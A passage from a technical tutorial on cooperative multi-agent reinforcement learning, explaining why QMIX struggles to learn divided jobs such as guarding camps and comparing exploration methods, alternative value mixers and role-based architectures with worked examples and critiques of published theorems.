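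This is relative overgeneralisation again. VDN would rank the two jobs by exactly these averages. QMIX can rank them differently, but only 0.5% of its data comes from steps from which it can learn the value of three guards.

The averages depend on how often the teammates guard. Switching from hunting to guarding gains 10 if exactly two teammates are guarding and loses 1 otherwise, so guarding looks better only if

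$$11\,P(\text{exactly two teammates guard})>1$$

For seven teammates, this holds when each guards between about 8% and 58% of the time. If all eight choose at random between the two jobs, guarding has the higher average. But once everyone prefers guarding, each teammate guards 95% of the time, and hunting looks better again.

Gupta, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *UneVEn*, derived a similar condition for two agents that must catch a prey together. The team earns $r$ if both try and loses $p$ if only one does. Early in training, catching looks worse than moving away if

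$$r<p\left(\frac{1}{\pi_2}-2\right)+c$$

where $\pi_2$ is the probability that the teammate tries to catch and $c$ depends mainly on later rewards. With three actions chosen at random, $\pi_2$ is 1/3, and the condition holds roughly when the penalty exceeds the reward. If the teammate tries more than half the time, no penalty, however large, prevents the team from learning to catch. In both games, the remedy is to make the teammates cooperate more often in the data.

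A real guarding task is harder still because the formation has to last. In the example, exactly three agents guard at once on 0.54% of steps. The chance that the same three all guard again on the next step is 1 in 8,000, since each has a 5% chance of doing so. In the hunting game, the agents also have to fetch a defence tool first.

If you can script the jobs, you can easily add better data to the replay buffer by having each agent draw a job at the start of some training episodes and keep it until the end. If each of the eight agents independently draws the guard job with probability 3/8, exactly three will guard in 28% of those episodes.

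### MAVEN's two theorems

Mahajan and colleagues were the first to analyse how the monotonic restriction and exploration interact in QMIX. Their theorems use the game from the previous section, in which $a$ joint actions earn a safe reward $R$, $b$ near misses earn 0, and one joint action earns $R+\delta$. Theorem 1 assumes that all joint actions are sampled equally often, and its proof compares the squared errors of two monotonic tables. The first ranks the safe actions highest and must give the best joint action the same value as the near misses, so its error is $b(R+\delta)^2/(b+1)$. The second ranks the best joint action highest and must give the safe actions the same value as the near misses, so its error is $R^2ab/(a+b)$. QMIX picks a safe action if the first error is smaller, and solving that inequality for $\delta$ gives the bound quoted earlier.

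Theorem 2 implies that with epsilon-greedy exploration and a fixed number of training steps, exploring more can make QMIX less likely to learn the best joint action. This is surprising because more exploration normally helps a single agent avoid getting stuck.

The proof assumes that the team already plays the best joint action on a share $1-v$ of its steps and spreads the rest evenly over the others. Mahajan and colleagues chose this case because it gives QMIX the best chance to learn the best joint action. If QMIX fails even then, it should fail in less favourable cases too. Carrying the proof through gives

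$$\delta\le R\left[\sqrt{\frac{a}{a+b}\left(1+\frac{b}{a+b}\cdot\frac{v}{1-v}\right)}-1\right]$$

The right-hand side grows with $v$, so with more exploration QMIX can miss even better joint actions. However, the formula that Mahajan and colleagues print has $a$ where this one has $a/(a+b)$. (It also has $v/2$ in place of $v$, to allow for chance variation in the data.) For two agents with three actions and $v=0.1$, the printed formula without the allowance for chance implies that QMIX could miss a joint action with more than twice the safe reward, even though the team already plays that action on 90% of its steps. The corrected bound is negative, so the theorem predicts no failure. The bound becomes positive only when $v$ exceeds 0.57 in this game, and it is never positive in any game unless $v$ exceeds 0.5.

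The probability guarantee that Mahajan and colleagues give for the theorem is also weak for large teams. For eight agents with three actions each and an exploration rate of 0.05, the guaranteed probability rises above zero only after about 300 billion steps.

The theorem shows that heavy exploration can make a team lose a good joint action it has already found. This agrees with the camp game, where the split stops being the best fit once ε exceeds 0.64. The theorem doesn't show that less exploration would help a team that has never found the split.

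### More random moves: mixed evidence

Raising ε has sometimes helped a great deal in experiments. In *Self-Motivated Multi-Agent Exploration*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2023) changed only the final value of ε for QMIX and VDN on two very hard StarCraft maps, 3s5z_vs_3s6z and 6h_vs_8z. Most methods fail on these maps within 2 million steps, but QMIX and VDN both succeeded with the new values. This fits the earlier finding that lowering ε more slowly raised QMIX's win rate on two very hard maps.

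Zhang, Wang and colleagues got the opposite result when they let ε fall over 1 million steps on six StarCraft maps. QMIX and VDN did poorly, especially on the harder maps. The best schedule probably depends on the map and the other settings, so it is worth trying several before replacing anything else.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues adapt each agent's exploration rate during training. Their method, SMMAE, trains a network to predict an agent's action from its teammates' observations. If the prediction is good, the team is already coordinating, and the agent explores more to escape a habit. If it is poor, the agent returns to its lowest exploration rate. The exploring agent also follows a separate policy that seeks out observations it has rarely had. In a team where everyone hunts, the actions may well be easy to predict, which would raise exploration at the right moment. But each agent still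 explores on its own, so the method doesn't make three of them guard together.

### MAVEN's remedy: one plan for a whole episode

Mahajan and colleagues' method, MAVEN, makes the agents explore together. At the start of each episode, a small policy samples a number $z$, usually one of 16, based on the initial state. All agents share this $z$ until the episode ends. Their action values depend on it, so each $z$ gives the team a different greedy joint policy. For example, three agents might guard for the whole episode under one $z$, while all eight hunt under another. Each $z$ also has its own monotonic approximation of the team value.

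Nothing so far prevents all 16 values from leading to the same behaviour. MAVEN therefore rewards the team for behaving in ways that reveal which $z$ it drew. A further network $q_\upsilon$ tries to guess $z$ from the whole episode $\tau$, and training raises

$$\mathcal J_V=\mathcal H(z)+\mathbb E\big[\log q_\upsilon(z\mid\sigma(\tau))\big]$$

where $\mathcal H(z)$ is the entropy of $z$, which is larger when the draws are more varied, and $\sigma$ turns the agents' values into action probabilities. The complete objective adds this term to the policy's reward and subtracts the usual Q-learning loss. The policy that draws $z$ learns from the total reward of each episode, so it comes to prefer the more successful plans. In deployment, the agents need a common draw at the start but don't have to communicate after that.

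The first test was a 10-step game for two agents. One joint action at the start leads to a return of at most 13, another leads to a return of 10, and a wrong move ends the episode. Over 20 runs of 100,000 steps, the median return was 13 for MAVEN and 10 for QMIX. However, the comparison put QMIX at a disadvantage because the exploration rate ε fell from 1 to 0.01 within the first 100 steps, the length of ten full episodes.

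MAVEN did much better than QMIX on two very hard StarCraft maps, corridor and 6h_vs_8z, and about as well on easier ones. Mahajan and colleagues also designed a map where two marines could reach an enemy through a short or a long corridor, and they blocked the short one after 5 million steps. The MAVEN team soon switched to the long corridor, but the QMIX team never recovered. This result is the most relevant to guarding because the MAVEN team kept a second plan available after the first had worked for millions of steps.

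In ablations, MAVEN did worse when it drew $z$ uniformly instead of learning which values to prefer, and worse still without the term that encourages distinct behaviour. The number of values of $z$ made no consistent difference, because each value gets less training when there are more of them.

### How MAVEN did in later comparisons

The method searches for distinct plans, but a team can behave in many distinct ways without ever guarding all three camps, and the theory doesn't remove this weakness.

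Later results were often poor. Gupta and colleagues repeated the 10-step game with 35,000 training steps, and MAVEN and the other existing methods only rarely reached the best return. Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2023) reported even less favourable results in *Conditionally Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They built all the methods on the same QMIX agent and trained each five times. EMC rewards agents for reaching situations where their own values are hard to predict, and COE is the method Zhao and colleagues propose. The first three rows give average returns and the last gives the win rate, with 95% confidence intervals.

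| Task | COE | EMC | MAVEN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Tag | 0.65 ± 0.09 | 0.43 ± 0.06 | 0.01 ± 0.00 | 0.40 ± 0.05 |
| Sparse Spread | 0.79 ± 0.09 | 0.41 ± 0.18 | 0.10 ± 0.14 | 0.29 ± 0.05 |
| Foraging, 4 agents and 3 items on a 15×15 grid | 0.41 ± 0.06 | 0.25 ± 0.07 | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 0.19 ± 0.02 |
| StarCraft, 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 0.45 ± 0.09 | 0.08 ± 0.14 | 0.29 ± 0.12 | 0.13 ± 0.11 |

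MAVEN performed far worse than plain QMIX on the tasks with rare rewards, where better exploration ought to help most. Zhao and colleagues tuned the settings on only one task per environment, which may have hurt MAVEN more than the other methods. Even so, MAVEN is not a safe default for a task that needs a split team.

### Counting what the team has tried

COE, short for conditionally optimistic exploration, gives agents a bonus for rare combinations of actions. During training, the agents choose one after another, although they still act at the same moment. Agent $i$ takes the action with the highest value of

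$$Q_i(\tau_i,u_i)+c\sqrt{\frac{2\log N(s,u_{<i})}{N(s,u_{<i},u_i)}}$$

where $u_{<i}$ stands for the actions that the agents before it have just chosen, $N$ counts how often a combination has occurred in state $s$, and $c$ sets the size of the bonus. COE adds similar bonuses to the reward and to the training target. It drops them all in deployment, so each agent can then act on its own history.

In the camp example, suppose the first two agents have chosen to guard. A third guard would complete a combination the team has rarely tried, so the third agent gets a large bonus for guarding. An agent that counted only its own choices would not get this bonus.

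Zhao and colleagues tested this idea in a game with eight agents and three actions each. One of the 6,561 joint actions gave a reward 90% of the time, and all the others did so less often. Learners with conditional bonuses quickly found the best joint action, even when their value estimates ignored teammates. Learners with independent bonuses were slow, and their results varied a lot between runs. Among the larger tasks, independent bonuses also did worse than COE on the harder foraging maps and in StarCraft.

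COE has to group similar states before it can count them, and the table of counts can take a lot of memory. The bonus is also larger for whatever is rare, so the team may spend a long time on useless combinations.

### Learning easier tasks first

UneVEn (Gupta et al.) uses easier versions of the task to produce better data. It assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known events, such as a kill or the loss of a unit. In each episode it draws several sets of weights close to the real ones, each defining a related task, and learns values for all the tasks at once. When the agents explore, they may follow the policy of a related task whose estimated return is currently higher than the real task's. They do this on most steps at first, and the share falls to zero during training.

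A related task with a smaller penalty or a larger reward for cooperation can be easy to learn. The policy learned on it then raises the share of cooperative actions in the data, which makes harder tasks learnable in turn. In the eight-agent example, guarding would start to look better than hunting once related tasks raised each teammate's guarding rate from 5% to a little over 8%.

UneVEn reached the best return in the 10-step game when its agents always followed the most promising task. It also learned to catch prey in a game whose penalties caused QMIX, MAVEN and other methods to fail. In StarCraft, Gupta and colleagues changed the reward so that the penalty for losing a unit equaled the reward for killing an enemy unit. QMIX and VDN then failed on many maps, including the one with eight marines on each side, which is easy under the standard reward. UneVEn outperformed all the other methods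 on every map tested.

The method has two limits. Someone has to know which events make up the reward, and the published version sums the agents' values as VDN does, because its way of combining policies needs a linear team value. For a guarding task, the choice of events matters most. If the only event is a kill, every related task also rewards kills, and none makes guarding easier to learn.

### Optimism and its blind spot

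An older approach has each agent give less weight to bad results, on the assumption that teammates caused them by exploring. Hysteretic Q-learning and lenient learning, which *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites as early examples, reduce the effect of updates that would lower a value. Zhang, Wang and colleagues apply this idea to exploration alone. They train a second set of agent networks that learns mainly from returns higher than its current estimate, so that its values approach the best return each action can lead to. When an agent explores, it samples actions according to these optimistic values instead of uniformly.

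Optimistic exploration works well if there is one best joint action. In the previous section's game, which pays 8 if both agents choose A and −12 if only one does, QMIX gave the best joint action a team value of −7.76. With optimistic exploration, the same mixer gave it 7.8, and the agents chose it. On all six StarCraft maps, the method's final win rates were also similar to or higher than those of methods that change the weights in the loss or the form of the team value.

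Optimism may help much less when agents can swap jobs. In the camp game, the team can earn 10 whether an agent guards or explores, as long as its teammate does the other job. In the eight-agent game, both jobs can also be part of a plan that earns 10. The two jobs then have equal optimistic values, so sampling from them is the same as choosing at random. The proof that the method identifies the best actions assumes that each agent has a single best action. Optimism should help more if the agents start from different positions and only some can reach a camp in time.

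### Exploring without giving up reward

Exploration bonuses have a general problem, because a large bonus can draw agents away from the task. A guard that leaves its camp to see something new may cost the whole team the episode. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*, propose EFXplorer, which looks for as much novelty as possible while keeping the team's return at least as high as before. For each step, it trains agent $i$ on

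$$\min\{A^{ext},\,S_i^{int}\}$$

where $A^{ext}$ measures how much better the joint action is for the team than its usual behaviour, and $S_i^{int}$ measures how far the agent's novelty reward exceeds a budget. If the joint action hurts the team, the first term is the smaller one, and novelty can't make up for it. The budget rises only when a recent episode has combined high novelty with an above-average return.

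EFXplorer did better than MAPPO and several exploration methods on three sets of benchmarks. In one task, eight agents, four on each side of a narrow corridor, had to pass each other. Some of them learned to step aside for a moment, although this moved them away from their goals. When the researchers simply added the novelty reward to the team reward, the result depended heavily on the weight on the novelty reward. In the corridor, a weight of 0.1 worked well, but 0.02 and 1 did worse.

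EFXplorer works only with policy gradients so far. It also protects the return the team already has, which could be a drawback in the eight-agent example. Unless several agents change at once, the team has to pass through one and two guards to get from none to three, and the reward falls from 2 to 0 on the way.

### Two tests for your own task

The first test is to measure, from the replay buffer of a failed run, how often enough agents guarded at the same time and for how many steps in a row. If that formation almost never appears, or never lasts long enough to earn the reward, the mixer has nothing to learn from. You can get the same measurements before training by running the hunting script with random moves at the ε you plan to use.

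The second test starts QMIX training with a team that already splits. The agents first learn to imitate a few hundred recorded episodes of the scripted split, and those episodes also go into the buffer. Ordinary QMIX training then continues at a low ε. If the team keeps guarding, its networks and mixer can maintain the split, and the obstacle was finding it. Longer exploration, jobs that last a whole episode, or demonstrations are then the easiest fixes to try. If the guards stop guarding in most runs, better exploration alone is unlikely to be enough.

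## Replace the mixer

If the training data contains the split and the team still fails to learn or keep it, the problem is probably a poor fit of the team value. Since 2019, researchers have proposed several replacements for plain QMIX. Each can represent the correct split in the two-agent camp game, at least approximately, but training can still converge to a different solution.

### Greedy joint actions that reproduce themselves

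Tao and colleagues explain these failures with stable points, the joint actions where the loop between fitting and data collection can settle. In newer methods, the greedy joint action also enters the loss directly, so it affects the next fit even if the data stay the same.

A joint action is a stable point if, when it is greedy, the best fit makes it greedy again. The point is strongly stable if every best fit keeps it greedy, and weakly stable if only some of several equally good fits do. A team can leave a weakly stable point at any time.

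The exploration calculation for the camp game already used this test. With ε at 0.1, GE (one guard, one explorer) reproduced itself under plain QMIX, while GG and EE led to each other.

A method is guaranteed to end at the best joint action only if that action is strongly stable and all others are unstable. Tao and colleagues show that Weighted QMIX, QPLEX and ResQ all fail to meet this condition.

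### Weighted QMIX

Weighted QMIX keeps the monotonic mixer and changes the loss, so that errors on good joint actions count more:

$$\sum_{j} w(s,\mathbf u)\,\big(Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol\tau,\mathbf u,s)-y_j\big)^2$$

Rashid and colleagues proposed two rules for the weight $w$, which is either 1 or a smaller number $\alpha$:

- Central weighting gives weight 1 to the best joint action and $\alpha$ to all others. Finding the best one would require a search, so in practice a joint action gets weight 1 if it is the current greedy one or if its target $y$ exceeds the estimated value of the greedy one.
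- Optimistic weighting gives weight 1 to any joint action whose team value is below its target, because it might turn out to be the best. Overestimated joint actions get $\alpha$.

A second network, $\hat Q^*$, estimates the value of joint actions without a monotonic restriction. The monotonic part selects the greedy joint action for the next step, and the target uses the $\hat Q^*$ value of that action.

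Rashid and colleagues state a theorem that for either rule, some $\alpha$ above zero makes the closest monotonic table pick the best joint action, whatever the rewards are. A small change to the camp game contradicts it. If EG earns 9.5 instead of 10, GE is the only best joint action. A table that ranks guarding first for both agents can give GG and GE the value 10 and fit the other two cells exactly. Its only error is on GG, so its weighted squared error is $100\alpha$. Any table that ranks GE first has a weighted squared error of at least $108.5\alpha$. Both agents therefore guard for every $\alpha$, and the team earns 0.

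The proof fails because it assumes that the table stays monotonic when you raise the value of any one top-valued joint action. Here GG and GE tie for the top, and raising GE alone breaks monotonicity. Tao and colleagues found another table in which the best joint action is unstable for every $\alpha$.

The standard QMIX network does better because it can't produce the table that causes the problem. The next table shows the result of central weighting in the original camp game, where GE and EG both earn 10. It assumes that $\alpha$ is 0.1, that all four joint actions are equally common and that each refit finds the best fit.

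| Current greedy joint action | Next, if the mixer can produce every monotonic table | Next, with the standard QMIX network |
|---|---|---|
| GG | EE | EE |
| EE | GG | GE or EG |
| GE | GG | GE |

The standard network reaches a split from every starting point and stays there. The more flexible mixer leaves the split and then alternates between both agents guarding and both exploring. This calculation is for two agents, and a larger team may behave differently.

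The choice of $\alpha$ is also awkward. The proof asks for an $\alpha$ below

$$\frac{\Delta^2(1-\gamma)^2}{R^2\,|U|^n}$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best and second-best values, $R$ the range of the rewards and $|U|^n$ the number of joint actions. For eight agents with seven actions, a gap of a tenth of the range and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is about $2\times10^{-13}$. Rashid and colleagues used 0.1 in a hunting task and 0.5 or 0.75 in StarCraft, where performance dropped considerably when $\alpha$ was too low.

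In 2020 experiments, Weighted QMIX solved a hunting task that punished lone attempts to catch prey, and learned it faster than QTRAN. QMIX and QPLEX failed, as did QMIX with only the weighting or only $\hat Q^*$. In StarCraft, the weighted versions coped better than QMIX with long exploration, but they did worse on the corridor map until the architecture of $\hat Q^*$ was changed.

The theory also assumes that every agent sees the full state. *On Stateful Value Factorization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marchesini, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) proves that feeding the state to the mixers of QMIX and QPLEX adds no bias when agents see only part of it. The proof doesn't carry over to Weighted QMIX.

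### QTRAN

QTRAN, from Son and colleagues, trains an unrestricted team value $Q$ and, beside it, a plain sum of agent values. The sum doesn't have to match the team value everywhere. It only has to meet two conditions:

$$\sum_i Q_i(\tau_i,u_i)-Q(\boldsymbol\tau,\mathbf u)+V(\boldsymbol\tau)\;\begin{cases}=0 & \text{for the greedy joint action}\\ \ge 0 & \text{for every other joint action}\end{cases}$$

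The term $V$ corrects for what the agents can't see and is zero if they see everything. If both conditions hold, the agents' own best actions form the best joint action. QTRAN adds two penalties to the usual Q-learning loss, one for each condition.

In Son and colleagues' game, the team earns 8 if both agents choose A and −12 if only one does. QTRAN learned agent values of 3.84 and 4.16 for A, which add up to 8. When only one agent chose A, the sum was as high as 6.13, far above the true −12, but the second condition allows this overestimate.

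Interchangeable jobs cause trouble here as well. Suppose GE is greedy in the camp game, so its two agent values add up to 10. EG also earns 10, so its values must add up to at least 10. But neither agent can value its EG action above its greedy one, so the sum for EG can only reach 10 if both agents value guarding and exploring equally. If EG earns 9.5 instead, the agents can prefer the correct jobs. Each agent's preference is the gap between its two values, and the two gaps can add up to at most 0.5, so a small training error can reverse the preferences.

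The second condition is also loose enough to destabilise training. A variant, QTRAN-alt, keeps the sum closer to the true values by requiring the difference to be exactly zero for at least one of an agent's actions, whatever the others do. In a hunting game with four agents and a penalty of 1.5 for a lone catch, the basic version never earned a positive reward, while the variant was still improving after 10 million steps.

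Amato points out that QTRAN's proofs show only that the method satisfies IGM, although people often describe it as able to represent every team value that satisfies IGM. Rashid and colleagues interpret QTRAN as a relative of Weighted QMIX that uses VDN's sum as its mixer and gives overestimated joint actions no weight.

### QPLEX

In contrast to QTRAN's penalties, QPLEX builds IGM into the network. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *QPLEX*, split each agent value into the value of the agent's best action, $V_i$, and an advantage $A_i=Q_i-V_i$, which is zero for the best action and negative for the others. The team value is

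$$Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol\tau,\mathbf u)=\sum_i V_i(\boldsymbol\tau)+\sum_i \lambda_i(\boldsymbol\tau,\mathbf u)\,A_i(\boldsymbol\tau,u_i),\qquad \lambda_i>0$$

The second sum is zero for the greedy joint action and negative for any worse one, so IGM always holds. Because the weights $\lambda_i$ depend on the whole joint action, QPLEX can fit the camp game almost exactly when GE is greedy. Any mixer that can represent every value function that satisfies IGM can do the same.

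The weakness appears when the team starts with the wrong greedy joint action. Suppose both agents currently guard and all four joint actions are equally common. GE earns 10 and GG earns 0, but GE can't have a higher team value than GG. The best fit assigns 6.67 to each of GG, GE and EG. To raise GE as far as possible, training pushes the weight on agent 2's advantage towards zero. Once the weight is zero, agent 2's value for exploring no longer affects the team value of GE, so it receives no error signal and stays low, which leaves the team stuck with two guards.

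The same happens if both agents start by exploring, with a compromise of 5. All four joint actions in this game are therefore stable points of QPLEX, and the starting parameters decide which one the team learns. Tao and colleagues give two examples with three stable joint actions, only one of which is the best. In one example, plain QMIX finds the best joint action easily.

Wang and colleagues reported that QPLEX learned the best joint action in a harder version of Son and colleagues' game and clearly outperformed earlier methods in StarCraft. But Marchesini and colleagues showed that the usual implementations can't represent every IGM team value, because they compute the weights from the state instead of the agents' joint history. Their method, DuelMIX, learns $V_i$ and $A_i$ separately and uses the joint history to combine the $V_i$.

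DuelMIX did best in most of the StarCraft-like battles, where QMIX was competitive with QPLEX. In another task, two agents push boxes to a goal, and a large box needs both agents. With the older methods, one agent eventually pushed a small box. The DuelMIX agents did better by pushing two small boxes at the same time, but they still did not push the large box.

### ResQ

ResQ, which Shen and colleagues published in 2022, adds a correction to a monotonic team value:

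$$Q_{tot}=Q_{mon}+w_r\,Q_r,\qquad Q_r\le 0$$

$Q_{mon}$ comes from a QMIX-style mixer, and $w_r$ is 0 for the greedy joint action and 1 for all others. The correction $Q_r$ can lower the value of any non-greedy joint action, so $Q_{mon}$ can overestimate it.

Tao and colleagues proved that only the best joint actions are stable under ResQ, but that their stability is always weak. In the camp game, suppose GE is greedy and $Q_{mon}$ gives it its true value of 10. $Q_{mon}$ may then be 12 for GG, 11 for EG and 9 for EE, because the correction can bring these down to their rewards of 0, 10 and −5. The loss is zero, but GG now has the highest $Q_{mon}$, which the agents use to choose their actions. So a team that has found the split can abandon it without any increase in the loss.

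### Fitting in several rounds

Tao and colleagues' own method, multi-round value factorisation, repeats the fit and each time removes everything that isn't better than the last result, rather than trying to make the best joint action stable in a single fit.

The first round fits the team value to an unrestricted estimate $\hat Q$ of the return, much as QMIX would. From the second round on, the target is the improvement over the previous round's greedy joint action $\bar{\mathbf u}^{k-1}$, with negative numbers replaced by zero:

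$$\max\{\hat Q(\boldsymbol\tau,\mathbf u)-\hat Q(\boldsymbol\tau,\bar{\mathbf u}^{k-1}),\;0\}$$

Their example is their version of Son and colleagues' game, which pays 8 if both agents choose A, 5 if both choose C and 3 if both choose B. The steps are:

1. The first fit picks C for both agents, which earns 5.
2. Subtracting 5 and clipping leaves a target of 3 for both choosing A and zero for the other eight joint actions. A monotonic mixer fits this table exactly, and both agents choose A.
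3. Nothing is better than 8, so the third target is zero everywhere. The third result is no improvement, and the team keeps the second.

Tao and colleagues proved that a joint action with the lowest target can't be stable if there is little exploration and the whole team explores at the same time. They conclude that each round can settle only on something better than the last, though a team may never settle.

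The camp game is such a case. If the first round ends with two guards, the second round's targets are 10 for GE and EG and 0 for GG and EE. With a mixer that can produce every monotonic table, the best fit alternates between GG and EE forever, but the standard QMIX network reaches a split in the second round.

The method also has a practical drawback that the comparisons below only partly reflect. Before each new round, every agent receives the previous joint action, so the agents have to communicate several times per step. The stopping rule also needs $\hat Q$, which takes every agent's history and, on most StarCraft maps, the global state as input. QMIX agents have neither when they act. Running three rounds also takes more computation.

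### Where the methods stand now

Tao and colleagues compared these methods in 2026 on risk-reward games, which give a positive reward only if all agents choose matching actions and a large penalty if even one deviates. With three agents and five actions, QMIX got close to the smallest positive reward, QTRAN and Weighted QMIX did moderately well, and the multi-round method always found the best joint action. With five agents and five actions, the older methods rarely got a positive reward, while the multi-round method usually found the best joint action. With five agents and eight actions, only 8 of 32,768 joint actions give a positive reward, and even the multi-round method often missed the best one.

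Their hunting task has eight agents and eight prey. The team gets a reward of 10 if at least two agents on a prey's cell choose "capture" together. If only one does, the team gets a penalty.

| Penalty | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | All methods learned to hunt |
| −2 | The multi-round method did best, Weighted QMIX hunted adequately and ResQ's results fluctuated |
| −5 | Only the multi-round method hunted reliably |

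The methods that failed avoided the capture action and earned about 0. With two agents, little exploration and a penalty of 2, QMIX has a stable point where both agents avoid capture. QMIX learned to hunt at this penalty when the exploration rate ε fell over 1 million steps instead of 50,000, or stayed at 1 throughout, but it still failed at a penalty of 5.

The StarCraft comparison is a count of the maps on which each method had the best or worst final win rate, with differences of up to 0.05 treated as ties. NA²Q is another monotonic method.

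| Method | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-round | 6 | 0 |
| NA²Q | 4 | 0 |
| QMIX | 3 | 1 |
| ResQ | 3 | 1 |
| QPLEX | 1 | 3 |
| Weighted QMIX | 1 | 2 |
| QTRAN | 1 | 5 |

Weighted QMIX probably deserves a better place in this table. Tao and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1 on every map, although Rashid and colleagues had needed 0.5 or more in StarCraft. Tao and colleagues traced part of Weighted QMIX's poor performance to a second network that barely distinguished between joint actions, and to agents exploring independently. When they changed both on one map, Weighted QMIX improved.

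The counts are also weak evidence about non-monotonic payoffs. On the map with three Stalkers against five Zealots, damage makes up 750 of the 1,000 points a team can earn, and one agent's action in one step changes the total only slightly. A monotonic mixer fits such a reward well. In these battles, the multi-round method did only slightly worse with one round than with three, and Tao and colleagues attribute the difference to agents learning what their teammates intend to do.

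### Removing the constraint altogether

Hu and colleagues took the opposite approach and let the weights of the QMIX mixer have any sign. The network then no longer guarantees IGM, but they argue that training restores it as long as the agents mostly choose their own highest-valued actions.

Their theory uses a one-step game with a single best joint action $\mathbf u^*$ and rewards $y(\mathbf u)$. The vector $q$ contains all agent values, and $\mu$ is the probability of each joint action when agents strongly prefer their higher-valued actions. The loss is

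$$\mathcal L(q)=\sum_{\mathbf u}\mu(\mathbf u\mid q)\,\big(y(\mathbf u)-Q_{tot}(\mathbf u;q)\big)^2$$

An unconstrained mixer can bring this loss to zero while the agents rank the wrong actions first. Theorem 3 says that such points are saddle points: in some direction the loss curves downwards, so training will leave them. The direction raises one agent's value for its part of $\mathbf u^*$, and the curvature along it is supposedly

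$$-\frac{2}{\tau}\big[y(\mathbf u^*)-y(\mathbf g)\big]<0$$

where $\mathbf g$ is the wrong greedy joint action and $\tau$ a small number that sets how strongly the agents prefer their higher values.

This can't be right. The loss is a sum of squares with positive weights, so it is never negative. A point where it is zero is therefore a minimum, and the loss can't curve downwards from it in any direction. The actual curvature in a direction $v$ is

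$$2\sum_{\mathbf u}\mu(\mathbf u\mid q)\,\big(\nabla_q Q_{tot}(\mathbf u;q)\cdot v\big)^2\ge 0$$

The agents' changing behaviour contributes nothing, because it only changes the weights of errors that are all zero.

In the camp game with 9.5 for EG, for example, suppose both agents value guarding at 1 and exploring at 0, and the mixer turns (1,1) into 0, (1,0) into 10, (0,1) into 9.5 and (0,0) into −5. Both agents guard because each values guarding more, and the team earns 0. Training doesn't correct this because every prediction is exact, which leaves no error to learn from.

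The proof also assumes that whenever $\mathbf g$ isn't optimal, switching one agent to its action in $\mathbf u^*$ raises the reward. Hu and colleagues' own Game A, which is Son and colleagues' game with the best reward raised to 12, is a counterexample. When both agents choose B, switching either one to A lowers the reward from 0 to −12. The assumption also fails for the hunters who need three guards at once.

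So the theory doesn't explain why the method works. In Game A, however, the unconstrained mixer reproduced all nine rewards and both agents chose A, while QMIX earned 0. Game B pays 12 if both agents choose A, 10 if anyone chooses C, and 0 otherwise. The unconstrained team earned 12 and QMIX earned 10. QTRAN and QPLEX also ranked the best joint action first in both games, although QPLEX's values for other joint actions were far off.

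For larger tasks, Hu and colleagues changed two more things:

- They replaced the learning target. Without IGM, the agents' best actions no longer give the highest team value, so the usual maximum would need a search over all joint actions. Their target uses the next joint action that the team actually took, as in a method called SARSA, and averages over returns of different lengths.
- They added a curiosity reward. One network tries to predict the output of a fixed random network for each state, and the team earns a bonus where the prediction is poor, which happens mostly in unfamiliar states.

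With both changes, the unconstrained method clearly beat QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN on three StarCraft maps and did well on three football scenarios, with five runs each. On football it learned slowly at first, then improved sharply. On two other StarCraft maps, 5m_vs_6m and MMM2, it learned somewhat more slowly than QMIX but ended up about equal.

The ablations show that removing the monotonicity constraint is not enough. Without the curiosity reward and the new target, the unconstrained mixer did very poorly on the map 3s5z_vs_3s6z, worse than ordinary QMIX. Adding either change to QMIX didn't help consistently. The results support the combination and show that a team can learn well without a monotonic mixer, but they don't show that training by itself repairs wrong rankings.

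The new target evaluates what the team did in stored episodes, including random moves and outdated behaviour, and Hu and colleagues don't correct for this. If guards often wandered off in those episodes, the estimated value of holding a camp will be too low.

### What to choose for which payoff

None of these tests requires lasting sub-teams. In the hunting task, two agents have to act together for one step, and then both leave the map. A method that succeeds there may still fail to keep three guards in place for a whole episode, so the following choices are starting points for a task with camps.

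| What the small reward table shows | What to try | Reason and main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The closest monotonic table gives the right joint action | Keep QMIX | The failure probably lies in exploration or parameter sharing |
| Acting together pays and acting alone costs a little, such as −2 against +10 | QMIX with slower exploration, then Weighted QMIX with several values of $\alpha$ | Both learned to hunt at −2 and failed at −5 |
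| Acting alone costs a lot, and agents can communicate at every step | The multi-round method | It alone hunted reliably at −5, but it needs the joint value network when the agents act |
| Acting alone costs a lot, and agents can't communicate | Demonstrations, or jobs that last a whole episode | No method whose agents act alone hunted reliably at −5 |
| Two agents can swap jobs without changing the reward | Weighted QMIX with central weighting and the standard QMIX network, or policy gradients with identity numbers | The support for Weighted QMIX is a two-agent calculation |
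| Agents' rankings depend on each other and rewards are rare | The unconstrained mixer with the new target and the curiosity reward | It needs all three changes, and nothing guarantees IGM |

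## Build roles or groups into the agents

A better mixer changes how training fits the team value, but it doesn't assign any agent to guard. Other methods build the division of labour into the networks, with agents that take on roles, join groups or receive sub-tasks from a planner. The role mixer that learned to defend the camps is one of these methods, although its roles exist only during training. Most of the others also change what the agents compute when they act, and several keep the QMIX mixer unchanged.

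### Roles that follow observations

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *ROMA*, gave every agent a role in the form of three numbers. An encoder network reads the agent's current observation $o_i$ and outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution. The agent draws its role $\rho_i$ from this distribution, and a hypernetwork $g$ turns the role into the weights $\theta_i$ of the agent's own network:

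$$\rho_i\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu(o_i),\sigma(o_i)\big),\qquad \theta_i=g(\rho_i)$$

Agents with similar roles have similar networks and learn from each other's experience. Their values go into an ordinary QMIX mixer, so the team value stays monotonic in each agent's value. Each agent computes its own role when it acts, without communicating.

Two extra loss terms give the roles a meaning. The identifiability loss ties an agent's role to its long-term behaviour, because a role that depends only on the current observation could change at every step. A second network $q$ predicts the role from the agent's history $\tau_i$, and the loss measures how far this prediction is from the encoder's distribution $p$:

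$$\mathcal L_I=\mathbb E\Big[D_{KL}\big(p(\rho_i\mid o_i)\,\|\,q(\rho_i\mid\tau_i,o_i)\big)\Big]$$

The diversity loss, which Wang, Dong and colleagues call specialisation, compares pairs of agents. Any two agents should either have similar roles or behave very differently. The training objective is to

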